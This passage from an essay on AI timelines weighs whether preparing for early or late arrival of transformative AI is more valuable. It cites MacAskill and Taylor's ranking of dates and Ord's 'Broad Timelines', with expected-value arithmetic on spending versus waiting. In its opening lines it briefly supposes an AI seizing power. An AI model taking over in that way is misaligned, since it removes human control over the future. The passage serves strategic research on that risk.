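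Some work aims to make the future better if AI doesn't take over. This work looks more valuable if AI arrives late, because a takeover is then less likely. A plan for sharing power, for example, only helps if AI hasn't seized that power. But MacAskill and Taylor aren't sure that people could improve the future more in that case. People would understand the problems better, but might have less influence. Those who worry about these problems currently have close ties to the leading companies, but a government or Chinese companies might be in charge later.

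MacAskill and Taylor rightly call this a rough note. They first thought that later dates would probably lead to better futures, changed their minds during the exercise, and say they could easily get a different order on another day. They also worked together, so their agreement in putting 2035 first isn't strong evidence. The distinction between the two kinds of work is more useful than the numbers. They also leave aside how likely each date is. If someone thinks 2035 is twice as likely as 2027, then even on Taylor's figures, preparing for 2027 is the better choice only if it reduces the risk by at least 2.6 times as much as preparing for 2035 would.

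### Planning when the date is unknown

The forecasts in section 2 differ by decades, so nobody can plan for a known date. In *Broad Timelines* (2026), Ord gives a median date of 2038 for AI that transforms the world, but his 80% range runs from three to a hundred years away. He argues that we can't wait for the uncertainty to clear up, because it will probably last until the event is upon us, when only crude responses will be possible.

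Ord puts the chance that such AI arrives within five years at about one in five. A book takes about five years to have much effect, so in judging whether one is still worth writing, he gives it 80% of the value it would otherwise have had. Investing money for five years is almost exactly as good as spending it now, because 5% annual growth multiplies it by 1.28 and a 20% chance of being too late reduces that to 1.02. Someone who shares Kokotajlo's view that there is an even chance of AI matching top experts by 2030 would get about 0.6 times as much value from waiting four years as from spending now, assuming that money is useless after that. They should spend now unless they expect to learn a great deal by waiting.

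A wide range of possible dates is therefore a reason to do several things at once. Ord thinks governments and universities do too little to prepare for AI coming soon, while people who already work on AI risk may be doing too little work that takes five years or more to produce results, such as founding a research field or training students. They also risk losing credibility if they talk as though the date were certain and AI doesn't arrive by then. A commenter on *Broad Timelines* replies that work aimed at an early date usually remains useful if AI comes late, while work aimed at a late date is less useful if AI comes early. That seems right for methods of testing AI systems, but less so for plans that depend on who currently runs a particular company or government.

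It also matters how quickly people can put a resource to use. A donor who sees AI advancing faster than expected can give away a fortune within weeks, but nobody can train a thousand safety researchers that quickly. Even people who want to save most of their money for later have reason to start training researchers now.
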